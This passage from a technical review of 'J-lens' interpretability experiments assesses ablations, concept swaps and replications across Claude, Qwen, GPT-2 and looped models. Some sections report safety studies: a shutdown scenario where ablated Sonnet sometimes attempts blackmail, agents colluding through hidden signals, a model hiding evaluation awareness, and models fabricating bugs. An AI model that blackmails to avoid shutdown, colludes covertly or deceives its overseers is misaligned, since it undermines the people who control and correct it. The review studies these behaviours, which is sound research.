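| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) | At or near the normal score, even under heavy ablation |
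| Two-step questions, trivia without answer options (TriviaQA), analogies, Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets | Well below the normal score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K), with the steps written out or answered directly | Much smaller loss when the model writes out the steps |

The first row shows that the model keeps some of its abilities after the ablation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Sonnet can still parse and classify text and extract answers from it, but can no longer form an abstract description of the context and use that description flexibly.

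Task format may also explain the difference. In all five tasks where performance holds up, the model chooses from a few labels or takes the answer from the prompt. In the seven where performance suffers, it has to write its own answer. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but performance holds up only on MMLU, and the main difference is that MMLU lists the possible answers. A model that has lost much of its information about a fact may still recognize the right option. Asking the same questions with and without options under the same ablation would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

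The rule for sparing atoms also favours multiple-choice tasks. The letters A to D are probably among the ten most likely outputs whenever the model has to choose one, so the ablation spares their atoms. The rule protects written answers less if the researchers applied it separately at each position. In the Michael Jordan prompt, for example, the ablation could remove *basketball* at "Jordan", where it is not yet a likely output, and so delete the answer before it reaches the end of the prompt. TriviaQA scores could fall for this reason even on questions that need no intermediate step.

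The result for written-out mathematics is harder to explain by format, because the model writes much more text than when it answers directly. If the ablation only caused occasional errors in free writing, longer solutions would have more chances to go wrong. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that once the model has written down an intermediate result, it no longer needs to hold it in the atoms, because it can read it again from the text. Each step is also easier than the whole problem, so the model may have a larger margin for error on each one. Testing single-step problems of matched difficulty would help separate these explanations.

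The researchers also applied the ablation to text like the model's training data. At most positions, it changed the next-token prediction much less than it did on the two-step questions. This is partly because the sparing rule protects the atom of the most likely next word. The average also includes many words that are easy to predict from grammar or the immediately preceding text.

Some of the predictions that changed depend on the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech, or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The removed atoms often had labels related to these inferences. Without those atoms, the model remained fluent but produced a more generic continuation. These are selected examples, but they connect the general loss of performance to particular missing content, which the task scores alone don't show.

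### What a matched control would remove

Gurnee and colleagues compared the medium ablation with the removal of random directions. Such directions are barely active in any given activation. If V contains the ten directions to remove, projecting out their span removes this share of the activation's squared length:

‖VV⁺h‖² / ‖h‖²

Ten random directions in d dimensions capture on average 10/d of a vector's squared norm, or 0.25% when d is 4,000. The strongest atoms probably account for several percent, judging by the sparse decompositions. The random control therefore removes far less than ablating the strongest atoms does, unless the researchers adjusted its size, which they don't mention doing.

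Part of this gap comes from picking the most active atoms out of a whole vocabulary. A fairer random control would remove the ten most active of 100,000 random directions. In 4,000 dimensions, this would take away about 4% of the squared length.

Even that control would not remove anything with a consistent meaning. Enlarging a random edit has a different drawback, because beyond a certain size it reverses the component along a direction instead of removing it. A better control would remove content that the model has computed and that is equally active but not aligned with atoms, using edits of the same size at the same layers and positions. Sparse-autoencoder features whose J-lens readouts are not concentrated on a few words would be suitable. If removing these features damaged the same seven tasks, those tasks might just be fragile. There would be much stronger evidence that the seven tasks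 depend on atoms if they remained intact, whether or not other tasks were damaged.

The researchers describe no such control for the fourteen tasks, but they did run matched controls in an experiment on experiential language. They asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed the ten strongest atoms in layers 38 to 54. A language model then judged whether the replies used the language of experience. The ablation sharply reduced the score in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose replies became detached and mechanical. The size-matched controls, which weaken the activation along other directions, left the score near its normal level. The effect was therefore specific to the atoms, though it was partly predictable from their labels, since *thinking* had been among the top ten words at 58% of the combinations of layer and reply position. Descriptions of a person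 opening a long-awaited letter changed in the same way, so the effect was not limited to the model's descriptions of itself. Short stories also lost experiential language, but their quality fell only slightly. The experiment measured a style of description, so it can't establish whether the model has experiences.

In that experiment, removing more atoms or using later layers tended to make the replies incoherent. Among the fourteen tasks, incoherent writing would lower the scores for summaries, translations and sonnets whether or not the model had lost the relevant concepts. The two-step questions are less affected because their answers are short.

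### Ablations in other models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports an independent set of ablations that used smaller edits. It tested Qwen3.6-27B and two looped models, which pass an activation through the same layers several times. Removing the atom for the concept a question was about left 61% to 72% of the answers unchanged, depending on the model, while removing an unrelated word's atom as a control left all of them unchanged.

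The difference is evidence that the right atom matters, but removing it left most answers unchanged. This fits Nanda's expectation, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, that ablating an atom removes only a fraction of the concept. He notes that subtracting more of the atom could compensate, but would also add more of its error. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 0) and the atom along (0.8, 0.6). Projecting the atom out of (1, 0) leaves (0.36, −0.48), which still contains 36% of the concept and has a new component in the second direction. The model might use that direction for something unrelated.

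Removing several atoms can remove more of the concept than removing one. In Qwen, removing ten atoms left 64% of the answers unchanged, compared with 97% for the control. Wang and Reid warn that a test can show no measurable effect with one direction but show one with ten. An unchanged answer after removing a single atom is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

A model can also recompute a concept after an ablation removes it. Ouro-2.6B, one of the looped models, applies its 48 layers four times. Each loop tends to reconstruct the original content, so an ablation has to continue through every remaining loop to be effective. In Huginn-0125, the other looped model, ablations act only within a window of about two repetitions of a four-layer block, and editing the last window works as well as editing all of them.

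If later layers of an ordinary transformer also restore removed concepts, that could partly explain why heavy ablation does more damage than light ablation. The result of a broad ablation is also hard to trace to particular layers, because it can combine opposite effects at different depths, as in the task of avoiding France.

### Removing the model's words for a test

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read the emails, the J-lens showed *leverage* and *threat*, but also *fake* and *fictional*. In its written reasoning, the model often called the situation a test before declining to blackmail the executive. If recognizing the test helps keep the model from blackmailing him, removing the atoms for that recognition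 should make blackmail more common.

Gurnee and colleagues collected words from the top 20 readouts across six versions of the scenario. They kept those that clearly expressed that the situation was artificial, which gave a list of 28 tokens, including *benchmark*, *simulation* and fragments such as *hypoth*. They removed these atoms at every token position in the layers with coherent readouts, then sampled 30 replies for each version of the scenario:

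| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| States that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The circularity objection applies to the first row, so the fall in stated recognition partly follows from the method. The result is not entirely trivial, because the list doesn't include *test*, the word the model used when it called the scenario a test of its ethics. But the list does include *testing*, and its atom probably overlaps with the one for *test*.

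The second row is better evidence, because the definitions of these atoms don't imply that removing them makes blackmail more likely. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 180 is about 4% to 12%, while 0 out of 180 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. These intervals treat the replies as independent, although they come from only six versions of one scenario.

The ablation might have worked only by stopping the model from writing that it was in a test, but a rough calculation makes this less likely. In the undisturbed runs, about 52 of the 180 replies didn't mention a test, and none of those contained a blackmail attempt. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce blackmail at the rate seen after the ablation, we would expect about four attempts among those 52 replies, and the probability of seeing none would be about 2%. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the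 replies that didn't mention a test may have differed in other ways.

A more serious weakness is that Gurnee and colleagues compare the ablated model only with the undisturbed one and report no control that removes an equal number of unrelated atoms. Removing 28 atoms from every position across a wide band could weaken the model's judgment in general, although many of these atoms overlap, so removing them takes out less than removing 28 separate ones would. A good control would remove 28 atoms that are equally active in the scenario but unrelated to tests, such as those for words about offices or email, with edits of the same size.

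Removing *fake*, *sham* and *fals* from Sonnet might weaken its recognition that an action is deceptive, as well as its recognition of a test, because these words can also refer to dishonest behaviour. In audits of Opus 4.6, *fake* appeared in the readout when the model was about to present an invented software bug as real. Removing unrelated words as a control would not rule out this explanation. Removing only *benchmark*, *simulation* and *experiment*, which suggest a test without suggesting dishonesty, would help to distinguish the two effects. If Gurnee and colleagues' interpretation is correct, this should still increase blackmail.

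In some of the ablated replies, the model treated the shutdown as real and reasoned that blackmail was its only option, which supports that interpretation. Suppressing a different kind of direction, a sparse-autoencoder feature whose readouts included *fake*, *fraud* and *suspicious*, also reduced stated recognition, from 28 of 50 replies to 10. The change in stated recognition is therefore less likely to be peculiar to J-lens atoms, but this feature's readouts are also ambiguous between a fake situation and a fraudulent act.

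Even with the atoms removed, 93% of the replies contained no blackmail attempt, and in most of those the model refused on ethical grounds. Recognizing the test was therefore probably only one of several reasons the model did not attempt blackmail.

In another ablation by label, Gurnee and colleagues studied a method that trains Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on ethical principles when a question asks for them. On a benchmark of scenarios with hidden deceptive instructions, which never ask for a reflection, the training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 63 atoms for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.23. It also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48, so the training still lowered the score by 0.25, compared with 0.33 without the ablation. By this comparison, only about a quarter of the benefit depended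 on the atoms. The result was clearer on a second benchmark, where the model has to summarize work in which it fabricated a bug. There, removing 176 atoms raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. The untrained model is a useful but imperfect control, because these atoms were less active in it and removing them therefore changed less. The researchers do not describe a control that removes the same number of unrelated atoms.

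### Removing a false premise

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) did include an unrelated word in their experiment on Minerva-7B-Instruct, an Italian model whose training text was mostly Italian and English, in equal parts. For each of 25 facts, they introduced the same falsehood in five ways. In an invented example, a question might ask about the climate of Sydney, "the capital of Australia", or state that Sydney is the capital and then ask whether this is true.

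The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the prompt was a question about something else that presupposed them. When the prompt stated the falsehood and ended with a request for the truth, the model accepted only one to four. It had evidently learned many of the correct facts but didn't use them to correct the false premise.

Davide and Collovà called the true answer suppressed if the model repeated the falsehood while the J-lens ranked the true word highly in the later middle layers. They then removed the false word's atom during generation. In the invented example, they would remove *Sydney* and check whether the model mentions Canberra. The correct answer returned in 11 of 25 suppressed cases. It never returned when they instead removed a random direction, the atom of an unrelated word, or the atom of the true word.

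The gap between 11 and 0 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, at about 27% to 63%. Two people judged the replies without knowing the condition. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was correct, and the remaining disagreement matters with only 25 cases.

Removing the true word's atom could hardly restore the true answer, so this control's failure was predictable. The random direction and the unrelated word's atom were probably almost inactive, so removing them would have changed little. A closer control would remove the atom for another word that the prompt activates, such as *climate* in the invented example. Another would remove the atom for a different false answer, with the edit scaled to the same size.

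It is also unclear how much the result depends on the middle layers. If *Canberra* is already the second most likely answer, any method that prevents the model from saying "Sydney" could make it say "Canberra". The researchers could test this by leaving the activations unchanged and setting the output score of the false word to its minimum. If the same 11 corrections appeared, the ablation would show which answer comes second, but not that the false atom suppresses the true one inside the model. If few appeared, that would be strong evidence that removing the false word changes the later computation.

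This control is important because the ablation covered layers 19 to 29 of 32, where atoms may already be close to output directions. Directions taken straight from the unembedding matrix also restored answers, so the effect doesn't require a J-lens.

Davide and Collovà contrast the result with a linear probe for truth, which they trained on 640 prompts. The probe classified new examples with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but removing its direction restored none of the answers. They conclude that information can be readable without controlling what the model says.

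Other experiments support that general conclusion, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. A direction that distinguishes true from false statements doesn't represent the particular falsehood in the prompt. If the model uses the direction to recognize truth, removing it should make errors more common, and there is no clear reason removal should restore correct answers. A fairer test would remove the direction when the model already answers correctly and count the new errors, or strengthen it when the model accepts a falsehood.

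### Hidden signals and silent recognition

Two studies apply the J-lens to AI agents and safety tests, but only one edits the atoms. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* first uses the lens to look for words about misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, just before it replies. Such words appeared in 86 of 100 agents instructed to collude, and in 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions. This is evidence about what the activations contain, but the experiment doesn't test whether the agents need those words to collude.

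In a separate card-counting task, one agent signals whether the count is negative, neutral or hot through apparently innocent remarks, and another agent, the receiver, decodes the signal. The researchers swapped the receiver's *Negative* and *HOT* atoms at every position except the last, where it gives its answer. The share of negative hands that the receiver decoded as hot rose from 2% to 30%, and to 57% at 1.25 times the normal strength. Swapping random pairs of words at this higher strength produced the same error in at most 2% of hands.

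The test is still circular when the last position is left out, because the lens averages over later positions, so adding *HOT* earlier in the prompt should tend to make the model say "hot" at the end. Swaps between random words don't test for this, because neither word is an answer. In this task, the receiver also uses the signal to decide how to bet. If the swap changed the bet in the right direction without changing the wording of the options, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the atom to represent the hidden count.

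The other study shows why choosing atoms by label can fail. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognizes an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tested whether various methods could predict the sign from earlier activations. The 22 J-lens scores measured how strongly the readouts favoured words about evaluation or deployment. None predicted the sign reliably.

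Donnelly and colleagues also steered the model, but along directions from linear probes instead of atoms, so their J-lens results are only readouts. These results still matter for ablation because researchers usually use the lens to choose which atoms to remove. If a model recognizes a test without activating words such as *fake* or *evaluation*, removing those atoms may leave the recognition intact. Unchanged behaviour would then be poor evidence that recognition doesn't affect behaviour.

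Researchers could run a cleaner version of the blackmail experiment on the same model by removing the atoms for *fake*, *fictional* and related words, then counting the section signs in its output. Donnelly and colleagues built their lens from the model before it learned to use the sign, so the definitions of those atoms contain no learned link between a test and "§". If the sign became rarer, and removing equally active but unrelated atoms did not have this effect, the removed *fake* and *fictional* atoms would have influenced the model's recognition of a test and not just the words it uses to state that recognition.

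## Repeating the tests with other dictionaries and other models

An edit along an atom can fail because the model doesn't use the concept, or because the atom represents the concept badly. It can also succeed because of a peculiarity of the dictionary or of the one model tested. Repeating the same intervention with other atoms, and then in other models, helps distinguish these explanations.

### The three lenses under the same edits

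Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, covering two-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. Each prompt requires an unstated intermediate result that is a single token.

They first compared the readouts, counting an intermediate as recovered at k if it ranked among a lens's top k words at one chosen position, in any layer. The J-lens recovered intermediates best in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations, and larger for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost no intermediates for associations and rhymes.

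They then ran an ablation test, in which they projected each lens's atom for the intermediate out of the activations. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without the edit, which is zero if the edit changes nothing. On the two-step questions, removing J-lens atoms caused about twice as much divergence as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens atoms. In a swap test, they edited the activations to exchange one intermediate for another and counted a success if the answer that fits the replacement ranked first. J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often in all three Claude models.

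The ablation result is weaker evidence than the swaps. A successful swap has to produce one particular answer, whereas KL divergence measures only how much the output changes. J-lens atoms consist mostly of directions with a strong average effect on the output, so removing them would probably change the output more even if their labels were no better.

Even the swap test may not be quite fair to the other lenses. Gurnee and colleagues applied every swap at normal strength, so the size of each edit depended on the activation's coordinates. If an activation contains less of the logit lens's *spider* atom than of the J-lens's, the logit-lens swap makes a smaller edit. Repeating the comparison with edits of equal size would show whether the logit-lens atoms point in worse directions or only produce weaker edits.

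The choice of lens matters less near the output. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens and logit-lens atoms for the same token are nearly orthogonal. Their average cosine similarity reaches about 0.7 by layer 58 (layers are numbered on a scale from 0 to 100) and approaches 1 in the last few layers. An edit there has almost the same effect with either dictionary, which may be why plain unembedding directions also restored true answers in Minerva-7B.

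### Why the best predictor shows the fewest steps

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens predicts the model's own next token, and the order was reversed. The tuned lens predicted it best at every depth, while the J-lens was worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens.

This happens because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction at each position. Take the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and suppose a middle layer represents 21 but also contains enough information to infer the answer. A perfect tuned lens would show 49 at that layer. Any probability it gave to 21 would count as an error, because the model doesn't predict 21 next.

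The conflict is greater for the rhymes and associations, because the researchers read the lens at a line break or a full stop. The next token there reveals little about the planned rhyme or the associated concept, so a lens that predicts that token well need not show either. The J-lens can show both because it also covers later positions.

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda attributes the J-lens's measured lead mostly to these later positions. J-lens variants that use only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. He adds that this measure probably understates the J-lens's advantage in earlier layers, because an intermediate counts as recovered if it appears in any layer, and it often persists into late layers, where the logit lens works well.

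If Nanda is right about the later positions, using a derivative instead of a fitted map may matter less than his argument for derivatives implies. Training a tuned lens to predict words at later positions would separate the effect of the positions from the effect of the derivative. If that lens recovered intermediates as well as the J-lens does, the choice of positions would explain most of the J-lens's advantage.

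### Changing how the J-lens is built

The J-lens has many versions. A push at one position can change both what later attention heads copy and which positions they attend to. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version that holds the attention patterns fixed, so the derivative includes only the first effect. They also varied the target layer and target positions, and tried medians instead of means.

The versions performed similarly, though the best one for reading intermediates is not necessarily the best for intervening. Taking the mean with the penultimate layer as the target was slightly better for reading. Fixing the attention patterns could increase the effect of ablations, plausibly because changes in attention depend heavily on the prompt and add noise to the average.

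The number of texts mattered surprisingly little. With ten sequences, the J-lens already beat both other lenses, and using a thousand improved it modestly. Nanda considers even the results from one sequence respectable. One sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of a source position and a target position at or after it, so even this lens averages over many uses of a direction, though all within one text. The result therefore need not conflict with the argument that averaging over contexts removes context-specific effects.

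Agreement among these versions shows that the results don't depend on small technical choices. But all of them are average derivatives over similar text, so they would share any flaw in that approach. Larger changes to the texts can matter more. For example, He and colleagues found that English and Chinese lenses gave different top words.

### Atoms for longer names

Gurnee and colleagues built a more distinct dictionary, the template lens, for words that take several tokens. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each stop just before a given word would naturally appear. The passages vary in topic and style, and none contains the word itself. For each word w, they averaged the activations at the last position of its passages and computed

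t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation for w, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The vector t_w is the direction a standard linear classifier would use to detect that the model is about to output w.

Although this method takes no derivatives, it can approximate one. Let g(h) be the probability that w comes next, with average P(w), and let μ_w be the average activation weighted by g. If the activations are Gaussian and g depends only on h, Stein's theorem gives

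average gradient of g = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(h)(h − μ) = P(w) Σ⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

When λ is zero, this points in the same direction as t_w. Neither assumption holds exactly in a transformer. The template lens measures only the probability of the next word, whereas the J-lens also covers later positions.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a prompt about Beethoven. The J-lens has atoms only for the first fragments of these names, *tch* and *beeth*, and swapping those changed neither answer.

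The researchers then tested 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer names. J-lens swaps succeeded much less often on the longer names, while template swaps worked about equally well on both. Readouts on 126 prompts followed the same pattern. A failed J-lens swap on a longer name therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a usable representation of the concept, because another direction in the same activation can control the answer.

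In the Beethoven example, though, the swap may insert part of the answer directly, because the template may contain some *German*. Passages that lead up to the word "Beethoven" probably often imply a German composer, and varying their topics can't remove this association because it belongs to the person. One test would be to compare the depths at which the name and the nationality take effect, as Gurnee and colleagues did for single-token concepts.

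Neither dictionary was clearly better on single-token concepts. Template swaps did slightly better on the new set and slightly worse on the original 50 questions. With samples of about 50, a success rate has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, so these small differences could be due to chance.

The template lens also has some of the tuned lens's weaknesses. It sometimes shows the answer too early instead of the intermediate, and a few irrelevant words appear near the top of many readouts. In the final layer, the model's next word was among the lens's top ten words only 67% of the time.

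### What agreement between dictionaries can establish

If swaps along J-lens atoms and swaps along templates produce the same result, that result is less likely to be an artefact of taking derivatives. But this is weaker support than two unrelated methods would provide, because both dictionaries use the model's tendency to produce a word, and under the assumptions of Stein's theorem they estimate closely related quantities.

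The earlier paper *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared a more varied set of methods. It tested the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. The tests used ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An edit counted as a success if the model then wrote the topic's word.

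For the lenses, they converted the activation into scores for all words, raised the topic's score to a multiple of the highest score, and converted the result back with a pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between atoms, so the edit follows a corrected direction rather than the atom itself. To compare methods fairly, they plotted success against the length of the edit relative to the activation.

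For edits of a given size, the two lenses generally succeeded most often, though a supervised dictionary did better on Gemma 2 2B. When the edited model's text stayed about as coherent as the unedited model's, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. The probes classified their data perfectly but needed much larger edits, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to irrelevant patterns in the training sentences. They attribute the autoencoders' weaker results largely to inaccurate labels. For instance, a feature labelled as referring to coffee sometimes responded to beans.

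Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any edit. Prompting was also generally better for the broader targets of religious language, gendered language and writing in French. The researchers couldn't use the logit lens for French, because no token stands for writing in French.

The tuned lens did well in this comparison because making a word appear favours directions that predict the output. It did badly in Gurnee and colleagues' tests because redirecting a two-step question requires directions that represent the intermediate answer. The circularity objection also applies to the lenses' success here, since their atoms come from the output scores of the words being counted.

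Bhalla and colleagues also found that the lens edits were nearly orthogonal to the autoencoder edits, even when both succeeded. Both edits could work through one useful component that their atoms share, so the model need not have two separate representations of coffee. For example, suppose later layers use only the first coordinate of an activation. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are orthogonal, but moving the activation along either one raises that coordinate.

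Measuring how well two dictionaries rebuild activations doesn't solve this problem. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing two dictionaries F and G by the difference in their approximation errors over typical activations:

distance between F and G = √(average of (d_F(h) − d_G(h))²)

d_F(h) is the distance from h to the nearest sparse sum of F's atoms. Suppose all activations are positive multiples of (1, 1), F has the single atom (1, 0), and G has the single atom (0, 1). F and G have the same error on every activation, so the distance between the two dictionaries is zero, but they capture orthogonal parts of each activation. The measure shows whether two dictionaries approximate activations equally well, which they can do without capturing the same content.

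A more informative test would swap *Tchaikovsky* for *Beethoven* along the templates while clamping the J-lens coordinates for related words at their original values. If the answer still changed, the model could use the composer without those coordinates. If the clamp prevented the change and clamping unrelated atoms did not, both dictionaries would probably be affecting the same later computation. If many different dictionaries pass this kind of test, the result reflects the model rather than the choice of dictionary, though the individual atoms are still only one way of describing it.

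### Reliability of steering across models

Steering methods that work on one model often work poorly on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. None of them edits vocabulary atoms, but one, DoLa, uses the logit lens. It compares the final word probabilities with those read from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. On a test of truthful answers, DoLa clearly helped Pythia and Llama 1, the family its inventors had tested it on. It did little for the other models and made some worse.

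The other two methods compress examples of a task, such as naming capitals, into a vector that should make the model perform the task without examples. In only 20% of model-task combinations, one of these methods, function vectors, reached at least 90% of the accuracy that the model achieves with five examples. Searching for the best strength and number of attention heads raised the 20% to 52%. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks.

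These results give reason to expect experiments with atoms to vary too. A single failure in a new model, at a layer and strength chosen for another model, is weak evidence that the new model lacks the representation. But Da Silva and colleagues also found many failures that no search over settings could fix, so poor settings can't explain all the failures.

### Nanda's verdicts and his replication on Qwen

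Nanda judges the main claims about the J-lens separately. The scientific claim is that models have a working memory, which he calls a "cognitive space", where they store some intermediate results while processing text. He finds the evidence for this overwhelming, though he doubts some details about the space and whether they hold in other models. He considers swapping unstated intermediate results more convincing evidence than any readout.

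The methodological claim is that the logit lens and the J-lens both give access to this space, and that the J-lens gives better access. He accepts this claim too, but finds it less interesting.

He is only somewhat persuaded by the practical claim that the J-lens helps researchers investigate worrying behaviour. He expects it to suggest hypotheses about a model rather than confirm them, and to produce many false positives. It also takes little compute, since computing a lens from four prompts on a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end processors.

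When Nanda, Blank and Bhatia built their lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, they left out the first four tokens of each sequence because these had unusually large activations. They found that reading and swapping both worked on multilingual prompts, and they also reproduced the results on misspellings. They count the associations as a success despite low scores, because their data had only one accepted answer per prompt and related words ranked highly.

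The multilingual swaps succeeded, so the lens can't have been useless in general, but it may still have been too noisy for harder tasks, which could explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

Qwen's vocabulary also made a new experiment possible because it contains many Chinese phrases as single tokens, including several that mean "what does this mean". The atoms for these phrases were active on puns, lines of poetry and other text that is hard to classify. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognize wordplay or continue a rhyme. For example, the steered model answered the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with advice about breakfast.

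A dictionary's vocabulary thus limits which concepts researchers can test, even if two models represent the same concepts. The evidence that Qwen uses this concept is still weak. The researchers chose the prompts because these atoms were active on them, and used the strongest push that left the text coherent. Ablating the atoms had little effect. Steering against an atom can push the activation well past zero, so it may disrupt a computation that doesn't normally need the atom.

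### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent researcher compared the J-lens and the logit lens on two much older models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The comparison tested only readouts, with no steering, ablation or swapping.

The first measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. A J-lens built from 30 sequences did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. In early layers, it typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. Using 150 sequences didn't change the outcome. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. The second measure covered tokens up to five positions ahead, and the J-lens did worse there too.

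The first result doesn't contradict the findings on Claude, because the J-lens was also the worst predictor of the next token in Sonnet 4.5. The result for later tokens is more of a problem, since the J-lens averages over later positions. But that result measures how well the lens predicts ordinary text, not whether it recovers an intermediate that the model never writes.

In a small model, a lens can have one of these two abilities without the other. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, *JLence* found that the logit lens predicted the model's next token at least as well as the J-lens in the middle layers. But on a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked *France* first by layer 6 and *Paris* between second and fourth in layers 7 to 13. The logit lens ranked *Paris* in the hundreds or thousands through the middle layers. A similar test on GPT-2, limited to questions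 it can answer, would be a better replication.

Part of the GPT-2 failure came from how the researcher built the lens. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from doing this in Sonnet. Even the improved lens lost clearly, and the researcher found no error in the derivatives when checking them against small direct changes to the activations.

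Rankings can also unfairly favour the J-lens. When the researcher kept only the largest 1% of entries in the lens matrix, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them common fillers such as commas. A lens can score well on ordinary text by always showing common tokens. It is much harder to pass an intervention test this way, because the intervention must produce one specific answer.

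### Eleven groups of tests on three models

Wang and Reid repeated eleven groups of experiments from the original study on Qwen3.6-27B and on two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. They call all eleven causal, but most change the instructions and then read the lens. Four edit the activations and score the model's answer:

| Test | Claude models | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
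| Naming task: swapped-in item in the top five | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| One swap under many questions: new answer first | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Two-step questions: new answer first | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Injected concept: its name ranked first | Most trials | None | 31% | None |

In the test of one swap under many questions, Qwen had 80 successes in 192 trials, compared with 76 for Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that such swaps are not limited to Claude. On two-step questions, Wang and Reid's 52% shows that the edit can redirect Qwen, but the result is harder to interpret because some of those successes may come from atoms that push directly towards the new answer. Nanda found that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate in the same Qwen model, and Wang and Reid report no such comparison.

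Ouro also showed the same pattern across categories as Claude. Swaps between countries succeeded in 33 of 48 trials and swaps between numbers in none, so the failure with numbers isn't specific to Claude either. The number atoms overlap more with one another than the country atoms do, with an average cosine of 0.64 compared with 0.36. For atoms of length one and the same difference in coordinates, this makes the edit about 25% smaller, which alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 33 successes to none.

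#### Failures from limited ability

A model that can't answer two-step questions can hardly pass a swap test on them. Without any edit, Qwen answered 57 of the 90 questions correctly, Ouro 43 and Huginn 25. Swaps succeeded on 47 questions in Qwen, 26 in Ouro and 5 in Huginn. As a rough comparison, these counts are 82%, 60% and 20% of each model's number of correct answers. Limited ability therefore explains part of the gap between the models, but Huginn's swaps succeeded less often than its ability would suggest.

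Size doesn't explain the other results well. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, did best on the naming task, and Ouro, the smallest model, was the only one of the three to name injected concepts. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which requires a readable prediction at the end of every loop. Such training can't be necessary in general, because Sonnet 4.5, which they describe as a standard transformer, also names injected concepts. The three models differ in size, architecture and training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

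#### Failures from architecture

Comparisons within one model are more informative than comparisons between models, because they hold size and training fixed. When Wang and Reid swapped concepts in all of the last three of Ouro's four loops, they succeeded in 38% of trials. When they swapped concepts in only one of these loops, they succeeded in 21% to 29%.

The rank of each answer at the end of each loop suggests two reasons why swaps in a single loop can fail. When swaps in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place and then fell to 44th, while the original returned to first. The later loops had apparently recomputed the original answer from the text. When swaps in loop 4 alone failed, the original answer was already in first place at the start of the loop, and the swaps typically raised the new one only to 11th. The swaps therefore have to begin before the model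 reaches an answer and continue while it can still recompute the original.

#### Failures from fitting the lens

Ouro also provides a clear case of the lens causing a poor readout. A J-lens that targets the model's final output showed mostly punctuation during the first three loops. When Wang and Reid built a separate lens for the end of each loop, they found meaningful words. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, *Italy* was readable from loop 2 onward. Someone using only the first lens could have wrongly concluded that the model had not yet identified the country.

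In Huginn, the two-repetition window that limits ablations also limits swaps, because an atom is useful only near the layer that its lens targets. Swaps in the last window succeeded in 25 of 192 trials, the same number as swaps in the last three windows together. Swaps in only the second-to-last window succeeded in five.

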